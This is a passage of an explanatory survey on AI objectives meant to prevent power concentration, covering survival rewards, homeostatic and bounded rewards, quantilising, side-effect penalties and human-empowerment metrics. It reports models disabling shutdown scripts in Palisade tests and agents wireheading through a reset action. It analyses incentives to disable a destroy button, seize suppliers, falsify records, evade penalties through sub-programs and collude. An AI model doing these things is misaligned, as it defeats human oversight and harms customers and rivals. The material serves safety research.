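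The method can also backfire if rewards are negative, which it assumes they never are. A program that expects to lose 10 in every period scores −1,000 without violations and about −43 with a permanent one, so it has a reason to drop the supplier. Adding a large enough constant to the reward fixes this. If the program can't avoid a permanent violation, it also becomes short-sighted about everything else, including any resource it should conserve.

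### Self-perpetuation as the only goal

Some people argue that the designer's choice of objective hardly matters in the long run. Freestone's forum essay *There is only one goal or drive* starts from the observation that anything that fails to keep itself going disappears. Organisms seem to pursue many goals, such as finding food or hiding from predators, but these behaviours exist only because they helped earlier organisms to survive and reproduce. Freestone expects the same of AI, so a system told to make paperclips would keep making them only if this helped it to continue. Most writers on AI risk hold the reverse, that the system would protect itself as a means to its given goal. On Freestone's view, an AI system is safe as long as its tasks have no connection with its own survival.

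A reader points out in reply to the essay that evolved creatures pursue other goals. Many people, for example, want sex without children. Similarly, if developers keep and upgrade an AI system when it satisfies them, the system might come to aim at satisfying them rather than at being upgraded. Freestone answers that people who do not reproduce will become rarer. That is a claim about which populations last, and it does not show what their members want. The survivors in Blume and Easley's markets, for example, maximise the discounted utility of their consumption, and survival is not part of their objective.

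Another error in the argument is to treat survival, a precondition for pursuing other goals, as the goal itself. A delivery driver needs fuel, but fuel is not the goal of the trip. Even if selection did favour systems that valued only their own survival, this would help predict which systems will exist but would not be a reason to build them. A designer could equally take it as a reason to prevent such selection, for instance by choosing which systems to keep by criteria other than their ability to survive.

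The strength of the selection depends on the environment. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) considers highly capable AI systems that can rewrite their own goals. It describes an exception to Bostrom's argument that a system would reject any change to its goal. A system that wants others to trust it may benefit from changing its goal if they can at least partly see the change. For example, a paperclip maximiser might truly adopt some concern for its programmers so that they let it keep running, and end up making more paperclips.

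Miller and colleagues distinguish three cases. A system far more powerful than everyone else can keep any goal. A system with a few powerful rivals will probably adjust its goal somewhat. When many equally powerful systems are on the edge of survival, each gives up nearly all of its original goal for one suited to survival. This is a thought experiment without data, but it poses a dilemma for anyone who hopes competition between AI systems will prevent a monopoly. A single dominant system could keep a good goal as easily as a bad one, while extreme competition could replace good goals with survival. Moderate competition, in which a system can lose some business without disappearing, would put less pressure on its goals than extreme competition.

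### Survival and shutdown

An agent rewarded for its own survival has a direct reason to resist being switched off. Under the randomly drawn rewards of Turner and colleagues, shutdown is sometimes the best outcome. If the agent instead receives a reward of 1 for every period in which it runs, shutdown is always the worst outcome. An agent switched off after the current period loses γ/(1 − γ) in discounted future reward, which is 9 at a discount factor γ of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. Only a completely myopic agent, with γ = 0, is indifferent to shutdown.

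Language models have shown some resistance to shutdown even without survival as an objective. In tests that the non-profit Palisade Research reported in 2025, several models sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of tasks, in some cases despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. Clearer instructions reduced this behaviour considerably, though not equally in every model. Researchers disagree about whether it comes from something like self-preservation or from a strong tendency to complete the task. In either case, rewarding a model for continued operation would add to the problem.

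Designers can leave the program's own operation out of the objective and score the survival of the firm or its suppliers instead. This removes the program's direct incentive to keep itself running, but an indirect one may remain. If the program is scored on the firm's survival and predicts that its replacement would manage the firm worse, it still has an incentive to prevent the replacement.

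## Bounded and diminishing rewards

A company that maximises profit always gains from more money, and so does one that maximises only its own chance of survival. A designer can instead use a reward that grows by less with each additional unit the system gets, or one that peaks at a target amount. Either can remove the gain from taking everything, depending on what the reward measures and how the system learns.

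### Logarithmic rewards

In a concave reward, each further unit of a good adds less than the one before. Suppose an optimiser divides 100 units between two goods and scores the sum of their natural logarithms, ln x + ln y. An even split scores about 7.8, while 99 units of one good and 1 of the other score about 4.6. Moving one unit from the larger amount to the smaller raises the score to 5.3. With the linear reward x + y, every split scores 100. If the first good's term has 1% more weight, the linear reward is highest when all 100 units go to that good, while the logarithmic reward is highest at a split of about 50.2 to 49.8.

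The designer has to apply the logarithm to each good separately, because when outcomes are certain, the logarithm of a single total ranks them in the same order as the total itself. In the earlier market, where buyers take 100 − p units at price p and each unit costs the seller 20, a single seller that maximises the logarithm of its profit still charges 60. Each extra unit of profit adds less to its score, but the objective includes nothing else for the seller to trade off against profit.

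A logarithmic reward can help keep several suppliers in business. If the score is w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the orders each supplier gets, the best policy divides the orders in proportion to the weights w₁ and w₂. Neither supplier ends up with nothing, because the logarithm falls without limit as its orders approach zero. But a supplier with 3% of the weight gets only 3% of the orders, which may be below its viability threshold, so the designer would still need a constraint like the one Mladenov and colleagues use.

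Diminishing rewards can also make collusion easier. If a seller scores each period's profit with a reward function u, the collusion threshold becomes

γ ≥ (u(D) − u(C))/(u(D) − u(N))

where C, D and N are again the profits from colluding, undercutting and competing. For the two sellers of identical goods, whose threshold was 0.5, these profits are 800, 1,600 and 0. If u is the square root, the rewards are about 28.3, 40 and 0, and the threshold falls to about 0.29. A concave reward reduces the value of the one-time windfall more than the value of the regular profits that a price cut puts at risk. A designer who uses logarithms to spread orders among suppliers therefore shouldn't assume that they will also make a seller compete.

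### Rewards with a set point

A logarithmic reward still rises forever. A homeostatic objective is best met inside a target range and penalises both too little and too much, as with body temperature. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give the standard formula, which they developed to explain how animals learn to meet their needs. An animal's internal state consists of several quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, each with a set point h₁*, h₂* and so on. The drive D measures how far the animal is from all its set points:

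D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The reward for an action is the fall in drive that it causes:

reward = D before − D after

If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the shortfall. An animal that is 10 units short of food has a drive of 100. The first unit of food it eats gives a reward of 19, the fifth gives 11 and the tenth gives 1. An eleventh would give a reward of -1. If the animal is also 20 units short of water, the first unit of food gives a reward of only about 4, while the first unit of water gives about 38. The larger need therefore takes priority, and the animal has no reason to keep collecting food or water after both needs are met.

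Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises its discounted rewards also minimises its discounted deviations from the set points. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive one step later and so on. Over an unlimited run, the discounted sum of rewards is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

so a higher total requires smaller deviations. The total can never exceed D₀, because an animal can't relieve more need than it has and later gets back only what it lost by becoming needy again. With a discount factor γ of exactly 1, the rewards over a finite run add up to the starting drive minus the final one, whatever happens in between. A program with this objective could cut a supplier's income for a year and then restore it without losing any reward, provided the supplier survived.

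The proof also assumes that the animal correctly estimates how much an outcome will reduce its need. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals like saccharine, which has no calories, because its sweet taste leads them to overestimate its effect. An AI system that regulates a poor measure of a need can make the same mistake.

### Several targets at once

Very different outcomes can still meet a target for one quantity. Suppose the single seller in the market above aims for a profit of exactly 700. It can reach this at a price of 30, where it sells 70 units, or at a price of 90, where it sells 10. The objective scores both prices equally, although the buyers' benefit is 2,450 at the lower price and 50 at the higher one. If the seller must also sell about 70 units, only the price of 30 meets both targets.

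In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) argue for objectives with several such targets. They point out that too much of a biological good harms what it is meant to serve. For resources with no natural upper limit, such as money, they recommend diminishing returns. They object to adding up rewards linearly because the best policy is then often to pursue one good and neglect the rest, which would be acceptable only if the goods were perfect substitutes.

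A common way to combine targets is to add up the squared deviations. One miss of 10 then gives a total of 100, while two misses of 5 give a total of 50, so minimising the sum favours several small misses over one large one.

The level of each target also matters. In the earlier example with two different products, each seller earns 200 under competition, 225 in a cartel and 250 by undercutting its partner. If both sellers have a homeostatic objective with a target of 225, the cartel puts them exactly on target and undercutting overshoots it, so even completely myopic sellers would keep the high price. If the target is 200, competition already meets it, but a firm that sets its own program's target has little reason to choose 200 over 225.

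### Satisficing and quantilising

Two other ways of limiting optimisation leave the reward as it is and change how the system chooses actions. Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting any action whose expected score reaches a set level. Unlike a homeostatic objective, it does not penalise going above that level.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilising in 2016. A quantilising system starts from a set of ordinary actions, such as the prices human managers usually charge, and how often people choose each one. It ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random, with probability proportional to how often people choose it.

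The table applies these rules to the single seller. For quantilising, it assumes that managers charge each whole-number price from 21 to 40 equally often and that q is a tenth.

| Rule | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 60 | 1,600 |
| Satisfice with a profit of at least 700 | anything from 30 to 90 | 700 to 1,600 |
| Get as close as possible to a profit of 700 | 30 or 90 | 700 |
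| Quantilise | 39 or 40 | 1,159 or 1,200 |

A satisficer may charge the full monopoly price because its rule doesn't exclude extreme actions. The outcome depends on which acceptable action it happens to find first.

A quantiliser can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it is among ordinary actions. If one manager in 10,000 would try to drive a rival out of business, a quantiliser with q at a tenth has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in each decision. This protection weakens with repetition, because at that rate the chance of at least one attempt over 1,000 independent decisions is about 63%. The protection also depends on how people already behave. If 5% of managers fix prices and all of their plans are among the most profitable tenth, the same quantiliser will fix prices half the time.

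### Language models asked to keep a balance

In BioBlue (revised February 2026), Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models can follow bounded and diminishing objectives over many steps in four text-only environments. At each step, the model answers with one or two numbers, and the program returns the new state and a separate reward for each objective, without ever adding the rewards up. The model sees the full history of the run.

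- In the sustainability task, the model harvests a resource that grows back faster when more of it remains. It also loses reward for large changes in its harvest.
- In the single-target task, it keeps one quantity within 10 units of a target while random changes push the quantity up and down.
- The two-target task is the same with two independent quantities.
- In the balancing task, it divides up to 10 units per step between two goods with logarithmic rewards and loses reward if their totals differ too much.

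Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each task ten times per model, with 100 steps per run. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini both largely succeeded with a single target. They did worse on the sustainability task, where Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much and GPT-4o mini too little. A full stock of 20 units could support a harvest of 5 per step, but in one run GPT-4o mini kept repeating harvests of 2, 3 and 4 while the stock stayed full.

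The worst failures came with two objectives, often after a long period of sensible behaviour. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities near their targets for about 40 steps, then raised one of them until it was more than 200 units too high. In another, it increased the amount by 5 on most steps and finished almost 11,000 units above the target. Near the end of that run, according to the reward formula, a single step brought a reward of 325 for consumption and penalties of more than 100,000.

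In one run of the balancing task, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all 10 units to the same good from the eleventh step onwards, and the final totals were 1,076 and 154. The model earned about 254 from the logarithmic rewards over the whole run, while an even division would have earned about 337. The penalty for imbalance was much larger. In the last step, the harvest earned less than 1 and the penalty was 460. A hint in the prompt about the need for balance improved performance but didn't prevent such failures.

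All of this behaviour lowered the models' reward, so none of it was reward hacking. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may copy their own recent actions, or fall back on maximising when they are unsure, but they did not test these explanations. They publish excerpts rather than failure rates because they aimed to describe the kinds of failure.

Both models are small, badly outdated systems from 2024. The newer models that Rehm tested managed a shared fishery much better than the 2024 models did, so some of these failures may have become rarer. But Rehm's fishery did not require an agent to keep a quantity within a range. BioBlue also tests only whether a model follows a bounded objective given in its prompt. It doesn't show what would happen if developers trained a model on bounded rewards, as Pihlakas and Kuriakose recommend.

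### Agents that satisfied the signal instead of the task

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents directly on a homeostatic reward. In one small grid world, DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In another, KeyCorridor, it must unlock a door and pick up a ball. Completing either task earns a reward of up to 1, and less if the agent takes longer.

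Metoyer added three needs, which the agent relieves by seeing new parts of the grid, picking up objects and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step, up to a maximum of 1. The drive is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 0.75, and the reward is the fall in drive. In half of the comparison, the agent also had an action that reset all three needs to zero without advancing the task. Using it amounts to wireheading, or tampering with one's own reward signal.

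The formula for discounted rewards implies that an agent can earn at most 0.75 from its needs, with or without the reset, so an agent that fails the task can earn no more than that. Completing the task is worth far more. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each grid and found that an agent could always earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and still reaching the goal.

The agents learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They learned to solve DoorKey in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. In KeyCorridor, they succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without the reset and 0 of 20 with it. The agents with the reset behaved almost at random. In DoorKey they usually picked up the key but seldom opened the door, and they collected between 93% and 96% of the 0.75 available from their needs.

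Bounding the reward removed the incentive to abandon the task, but the agents abandoned it anyway. Metoyer offers an explanation but does not test it. An agent that acts at random presses the reset about once in seven steps, which is enough to keep its needs low. So it gets nearly all of the bounded reward before it has learned anything, and the occasional reward for reaching the goal has little effect on its training.

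The remedy was a charge for each reset. The table shows the results for one version of DoorKey, with 20 training runs per row.

| Reward signal | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 |
| Needs, no reset available | 20 |
| Needs, free reset | 1 |
| Needs, reset costs 0.01 | 3 |
| Needs, reset costs 0.1 | 20 |
| Needs, reset costs 1 | 20 |

A signal that the agent could satisfy by itself was worse than no signal. Metoyer had predicted that a charge of 0.1 would be too low, but the remedy worked. However, the agents learned more slowly than without a reset.

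Some agents without a reset developed another fault. They repeatedly picked up and dropped the key, which relieved one need while the other two stayed close to their maximum. This became more common as the needs grew faster: in DoorKey, no run ended this way at the two slowest rates, but 18 of 20 did when each need grew by a thirtieth per step. The behaviour reduced total reward, much as single-mindedness did in BioBlue. It did not persist in KeyCorridor. These results may not carry over to other learners, because Metoyer used only one algorithm, almost always with the same settings.

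The same problem could arise in a market. A program rewarded for keeping suppliers' recorded incomes within a set range might learn to alter the records while the suppliers go out of business. Penalizing the program for altering records would help only if the designer could detect each change.

### Gathering resources to be certain

Even a system that pursues its target properly may have reason to take more than the target seems to require, because a homeostatic agent acts before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after the same cue every day. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared as the animals learned to warm themselves at the cue. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida,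 Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) adds that such an agent may accept a larger deviation now in exchange for smaller ones later, as the body does with a fever.

In a market, this kind of foresight can lead to monopoly. Suppose a program must keep 100 units in stock and its penalty is the square of any deviation. Each month there is a 2% chance that its supplier delivers late and leaves it 40 units short, so the expected penalty is 0.02 × 1,600, or 32. If the program's owner bought the supplier and gave the program's orders priority, the chance would fall to 0.1% and the expected penalty to 1.6. The program's target is still 100 units, but taking over the supplier lowers its expected penalty and deprives other customers of an independent source.

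Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, found this pattern in a simple simulation. Two agents need food, but only one can reach it. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step unless the agent eats. At every step, the agent with access either eats or passes food to its partner. Eating is always better for that agent's own homeostasis, even when its energy is already high, because it removes the 10% risk. Agents trained to maintain their own homeostasis rarely passed food, and their partners ran out of energy.

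One answer to this objection is to deduct from the program's reward when it takes precautions. In the stock example, buying the supplier reduces expected penalties by 30.4 per month, so the program has no reason to buy it if the deduction is larger than that. The deduction can be moderate because the reward is bounded, just as a small one was enough to deter resets in Metoyer's grids. A profit maximiser might gain much more from controlling the supplier, and the gain would grow with the market. But a moderate deduction is enough only if the penalty for deviations is bounded too. If a deviation can grow without limit, so can the resources worth using to prevent it.

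A tolerance band, such as the 10 units on either side of the target in BioBlue, also reduces the incentive by making small fluctuations harmless, though a shortfall of 40 units would still count.

Supporters of using several targets reply that taking over a supplier would disturb some other target. For example, the designer could set a target of 20% for the program's share of the supplier's output. Taking all of it would then add a squared deviation of 80², or 6,400, far more than the 30.4 saved. This protects only what the designer thought to include. As in the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, an optimiser has no reason to protect anything its objective omits.

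A penalty for effort also has a loophole. The program might write a second program that pursues the same target without the penalty, and let it buy the supplier. The designer can close the loophole by counting the second program's actions as the first's, but only if someone can trace those actions.

### Many agents with modest targets

Even if each agent wants only a limited amount, a group of agents can together take too much. In GovSim's lake of 100 tons of fish, five agents that each want exactly 10 tons a month can fish forever. If a sixth joins with the same target, they take 60 tons in the first month, and the remaining 40 double to 80. They take 60 again, and the remaining 20 double to 40. In the third month they catch all 40 tons and still fall short of their targets.

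The designer can add the size of the fish stock to each agent's objective, with its own set point, so that agents accept smaller catches when fish are scarce. An enforced limit on the total catch would do the same without changing any objective. With either method, somebody must decide how the agents should share the shortage.

An objective can also include other agents' needs. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of their food-sharing agent, with 20 training runs each. Letting the agent see its partner's energy made no difference to how long both survived. When they added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own, it passed food often enough to keep both alive. If it couldn't see the partner's energy, it passed food more often than necessary, and if it could, it passed food mainly when the partner needed it. A weight of one half was more than enough if we look only one step ahead.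 An agent with high energy that passes food to a partner with low energy has a 10% risk of dropping to low energy itself, so any weight above 0.1 would be enough.

This method protects only the parties whose needs the designer includes, and a firm is unlikely to add its competitors' needs to its program. Sellers with bounded objectives also leave customers available to a rival with an unbounded objective, which can then grow until it dominates the market.

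Finally, a single owner can run many bounded agents. Twenty copies of a program, each meeting a target of 5% of a market, would together give their owner all of it. To prevent this, the target would have to apply to the owner's total share rather than to each copy's.

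## Objectives that count how much power people hold

A designer can score concentration directly by measuring what people can still do, instead of limiting what each program takes. A takeover that leaves customers or suppliers with fewer choices then lowers the score, no matter how many programs carry it out. The idea's forerunners are penalties for side effects and a measure of control from information theory.

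### Penalties for changing what is attainable

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) measure an agent's side effects by the states of the world that it can no longer reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves

where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. Relative reachability compares the current state s with a baseline state s′, which represents how the world would otherwise have been:

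d(s; s′) = average over all states z of max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

The agent's reward is its task reward minus β × d, where β sets the weight of the penalty. If γ is 1 and an action cuts off 20 of the 100 states that could be reached from the baseline, the penalty is 0.2β. A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, so the penalty for breaking one vase is the same as for breaking a hundred.

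The choice of baseline can create bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is also penalized for irreversible changes that other people make, so it tries to prevent them. In one test, such an agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt has reason to put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken in that world. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing for a single step, and project both cases forward to include delayed effects.

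Relative reachability penalizes an AI system only for losses in its own ability to reach states. A system that took control of a market could probably reach more states than before, so it might receive little or no penalty.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, also penalises gains. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s,a) be the highest discounted total of auxiliary reward i that the agent could collect after action a, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

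R(s,a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s,∅)

where R is the task reward and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose the auxiliary totals add up to 50 if the agent does nothing, and taking over a warehouse would increase all of them, for a sum of 80. The penalty is 30/50 × λ, or about 0.4 at the standard λ of 0.67. This puts a price on the incentive to keep options open, which the theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* later described.

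In small grid worlds, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to make an agent cautious, even though none of them described the side effects to avoid. But the basic version failed a test with an off-switch, which ended the run unless the agent disabled it within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step in which the agent is on. At a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 and doing nothing is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty therefore reflects a difference of 1, although the real difference between staying on and shutting down is 250. Turner and colleagues suggest comparing the two choices after the agent has then done nothing for several more steps.

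The right λ is also hard to choose. When λ was above 1, the agents never completed tasks that ended the run. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system operates, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

The penalty's main flaw for preventing monopoly is that it still measures the agent's own options. If a program secured control of a supply chain for its owner, customers could lose most of their choices while the program's auxiliary totals hardly changed. The agent also receives no penalty for doing nothing, even if a monopoly is forming for other reasons.

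### Empowerment and the bystander

Empowerment, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, can apply to a person instead of the agent. It is the most information that the person's actions A can carry about the resulting state S′:

empowerment = max [H(S′) − H(S′|A)]

Here H(S′) is the uncertainty about the result in bits, H(S′|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. A person with four buttons has 2 bits of empowerment if each button does something different, and none if they all do the same thing.

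An assistant that maximises its user's empowerment doesn't need to guess what the user wants. But empowerment counts every distinguishable result, even those a person couldn't use. For example, a thousand unlabelled buttons with different effects count as almost 10 bits of empowerment. Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions.

A more serious problem for the balance of power is that the objective covers only one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects other people. In its grid worlds, a user and a bystander each try to reach goals that keep reappearing in new places, while an assistant moves boxes to help the user. Depending on the assistant's objective and abilities, the bystander had less empowerment than under a reference assistant, such as one that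 acts at random, in 27% to 96% of the layouts.

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the bystander must end up worse off. Suppose the assistant takes certain actions more often than the reference assistant does, and these actions help the user but each harm the bystander by at least a fixed amount. The bystander is worse off overall if these losses exceed its gains elsewhere. This requires no hostile intent, because the assistant's objective leaves out the bystander, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted attributes. In the experiment, more capable assistants did not always do more harm, and the amount of harm depended heavily on the objective, even in identical layouts. The bystanders followed fixed policies, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond after being blocked repeatedly.

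### From goals to bits of power

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose an objective based on a score for the long-term power of everyone in a population, calculated from individual goals. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presents the objective, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version from axioms.

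A goal is any set of states that a person might want the world to be in, such as all those in which the corner shop is open. The person's capability C for a goal is 1 if the goal is already met. Otherwise

C = γₕ × expected value of C one step later

where γₕ is a discount factor for the person, and C is 0 if the world has reached a final state without meeting the goal. With γₕ at 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to reach in ten steps has a C of about 0.90. The AI system does not try to learn what anyone actually wants. It needs a model of what a person would do if they had each goal, including the mistakes they would make.

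Heitzig and Potham require that C depend only on the probabilities of different futures, that it be zero exactly when the person can't reach the goal, and that its value at each step follow from its later values. They also require continuity and an independence condition like the one in expected utility theory. These axioms imply that C is some increasing function of an expected value, but they don't imply the simple formula above, which Heitzig and Potham call a pragmatic choice.

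The second quantity is the individual's power, in bits:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over all possible goals

A person who can reach any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits, so eight goals give 3 bits. The exponent ζ (zeta) gives more weight to goals a person can reach reliably. Suppose one person has two buttons, each with a different, certain result, and another has two buttons that each give one of two results with equal probability, with all four results different. With ζ at 2, the first person has log₂ 2, or 1 bit, and the second has log₂ (4 × (½)²), or 0 bits.

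Here the axioms determine more of the formula. If goals count independently and unreachable goals don't matter, power must depend on a sum over goals. A preference for reliability requires each goal's term to rise more than proportionally with C. Delay invariance, under which delaying every goal equally leaves all rankings unchanged, makes each term C raised to an exponent ζ above 1. The logarithm follows from requiring that a person's power in two unrelated activities add up. The value of 2 is again a choice, based on a symmetry between a person who controls everything and one who controls nothing.

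### Adding up people

The aggregate for everyone alive at one moment is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people

where ξ (xi) sets the aversion to inequality. With ξ at 1, each person adds 1 divided by their effective number of goals to the sum, and a smaller sum gives a higher P. The table shows the result for two people.

| Power of each person, in bits | Total | P |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 2.00 |
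| 6 and 0 | 6 | −0.02 |
| 10 and 1 | 11 | 1.00 |
| 11 and 1 | 12 | 1.00 |
| 10 and 2 | 12 | 1.99 |

Two people with 3 bits each score much better than two people with 10 and 1, even though they have fewer bits in total. Giving another bit to the person with 10 barely changes P, while giving it to the person with 1 nearly doubles it.

The formula rests on anonymity, independence between people and delay invariance. "Disempowerment focus" requires that adding an all-powerful person leave P unchanged. Heitzig and Potham then need only one of two further axioms. Under the first, moving power from a stronger to a weaker person always raises P. Under the second, some losses to one person are too large for any gain by an equally powerful person to offset. The outer logarithm again comes from requiring that unrelated activities add up, but this is required only for a single person because it is impossible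 for several.

A takeover shows how P works in a market. Suppose ten customers can each choose between two suppliers and have no other power, so each has 1 bit. The owner of one supplier has 10 bits and wants to buy the other. Before the purchase, the sum is just over 5 and P is about −2.3. Afterwards each customer has 0 bits, so the sum is at least 10 and P is −3.3 or lower, however much power the owner gains. A program that maximised P would not make the purchase.

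This protection is limited, however. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to k others who start with 1 bit each can't offset taking away one person's last bit, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ at 1, this covers gains to only one other person. If three people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. Taking away one person's bit and raising the other two to 3 bits reduces the sum to 1.25, so P rises. A merger that removed the only alternative supplier in one town could therefore score well if it helped two other towns enough. Protecting against gains to a thousand others requires a ξ of about 10, and eight billion requires about 33.

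### Adding up time and risk

The next two steps combine P over time and over uncertain futures. If P₀ is aggregate power now, P₁ one step later and so on, the long-term score is

L = −log₂ E[(2^(−ηP₀) + γᵣ2^(−ηP₁) + γᵣ²2^(−ηP₂) + …)^ρ]

where E is the expected value, γᵣ is the AI system's discount factor, η (eta) sets the aversion to unequal power over time and ρ (rho) the aversion to risk. Suppose η and ρ are both 1 and γᵣ is close to 1. Two periods with a P of 2 give an L of 1, while a period with 4 followed by one with 0 gives about −0.1. In a single period, a certain P of 2 gives an L of 2, and a coin toss between 4 and 0 gives only 0.9.

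The axioms for these steps again include independence and delay invariance, as well as impatience, which requires γᵣ to be below 1. They leave three possible forms for each step: one treats good and bad periods or outcomes neutrally, one favours variation, and one penalises it. Heitzig and Potham choose the form that penalises variation because they want the system to smooth out power and reduce uncertainty. The 2025 version already penalises variation over time, but has no separate parameter for risk.

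L has a problem similar to that of negative rewards in the survival objective of Milosevic and colleagues. Every period adds to the sum, so a short future scores better than a long one with the same power. If one person has 3 bits for a very long time and γᵣ is 0.99, the sum approaches 12.5 and L is about −3.6. If the model instead ended immediately in a state where the person had 0 bits, the sum would be 1 and L would be 0, a better score. The calculation must therefore continue after a catastrophe. If the person stays at 0 bits, the sum rises to 100 and L falls to about −6.6.

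Finally, the system does not always take the action with the highest score. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to

2^(βQ)

where Q is the long-term power expected after the action, in bits, and β sets how strongly the system favours better actions. The purpose is to limit the damage if the formula or the model omits something important. With β at 5, an action that is 1 bit worse than the only alternative is 32 times less likely. The system would still choose it about 3% of the time, and, as with quantilising, the risk adds up over many decisions. A soft choice rule therefore needs a separate block on irreversible actions.

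### What the objective leads to

Heitzig and Potham prove several results for very simple situations with one person. The AI system offers a limited number of options, because a person who sometimes chooses badly can lose power when given more of them. If β measures how reliably the person picks the intended option, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is about 19 when β is 3 and ζ is 2. The system also commits in advance to what it will do, because knowing this can help a fully rational person plan better.

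The system asks for confirmation when a person might give the wrong order by mistake. Suppose the person wants either A or B, gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and has a discount factor of 0.99. If the system acts on the first order, the person's capability C for each goal is 0.891. Asking for one confirmation raises it to 0.964, but asking for two lowers it to 0.958 because of the delay, so the system asks once. The formula in the 2025 paper gives two confirmations because it doesn't discount the first round. Neither calculation requires the action to be irreversible, but Heitzig and Potham argue that irreversibility adds a reason to wait, because waiting lets the person keep the choice for longer.

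Another proposition concerns a system with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. For most values of the parameters, it leaves the pause button enabled and disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. In one calculation, a person can attain 100 goals with the system's help and 90 without it. The system leaves the pause button enabled if the person would press it in fewer than about one in eleven steps. It leaves the destroy button enabled only if the person is very unlikely to press it. According to Heitzig and Potham, if the person would press the destroy button once in a thousand steps, the system leaves it enabled only if the person could attain at least about 92 of the 100 goals alone.

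The more people depend on such a system, the stronger its reason to stop them from removing it. Like Thompson's patient ruler, it could treat people well and still be impossible to replace. In the model, the person presses each button with a fixed probability, whereas people would usually want to destroy an AI system because they had noticed something wrong with it. Heitzig and Potham suggest including a small chance that the system becomes corrupted and begins to minimise human power. This should make a working destroy button more valuable, but they don't prove that the system would then leave the button enabled.

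The 2026 paper offers only a hypothesis about the division of resources, "without formal analysis", but the supplement to the 2025 paper contains a derivation. Suppose a system divides M units between two people, and m units give a person f(m) bits. If each further unit adds no more bits than the one before, an equal split is best. If f(m) is m², ξ is 1 and there is only one unit, the system gives it all to one person, because the sum is then 1 + ½, or 1.5, which is lower than the sum of about 1.68 for an equal split. With two units, an equal split is best. In this example, the objective concentrates resources only when they are too scarce to give two people much power.

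Heitzig and Potham also conjecture that the system will follow social norms that help people attain their goals, share useful information and settle conflicts fairly, and that it will withhold things people could use to harm themselves. An example in the 2025 supplement shows how strict this restriction could be. The system can give a person with 100 attainable goals a pill that causes a permanent coma. With a discount factor of 0.99, it does so only if the chance that the person takes the pill in any step is below about one in a million. People who regard the right to take such risks as part of their power would object.

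### Learning to open a door

The 2025 paper also tests the objective in a small simulation. For simple worlds that never return to an earlier state, Heitzig and Potham calculate all the quantities backwards from the final states. For larger ones, they propose training in two phases:

1. The system learns how each person would act for each possible goal. It assumes that people plan for the worst action the system has not ruled out, which gives it a reason to make commitments.
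2. With these predictions fixed, it learns each person's chance of success and how its own actions affect human power.

Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to settle reliably but are less sure that the second will, because the system's policy changes the capabilities its reward depends on.

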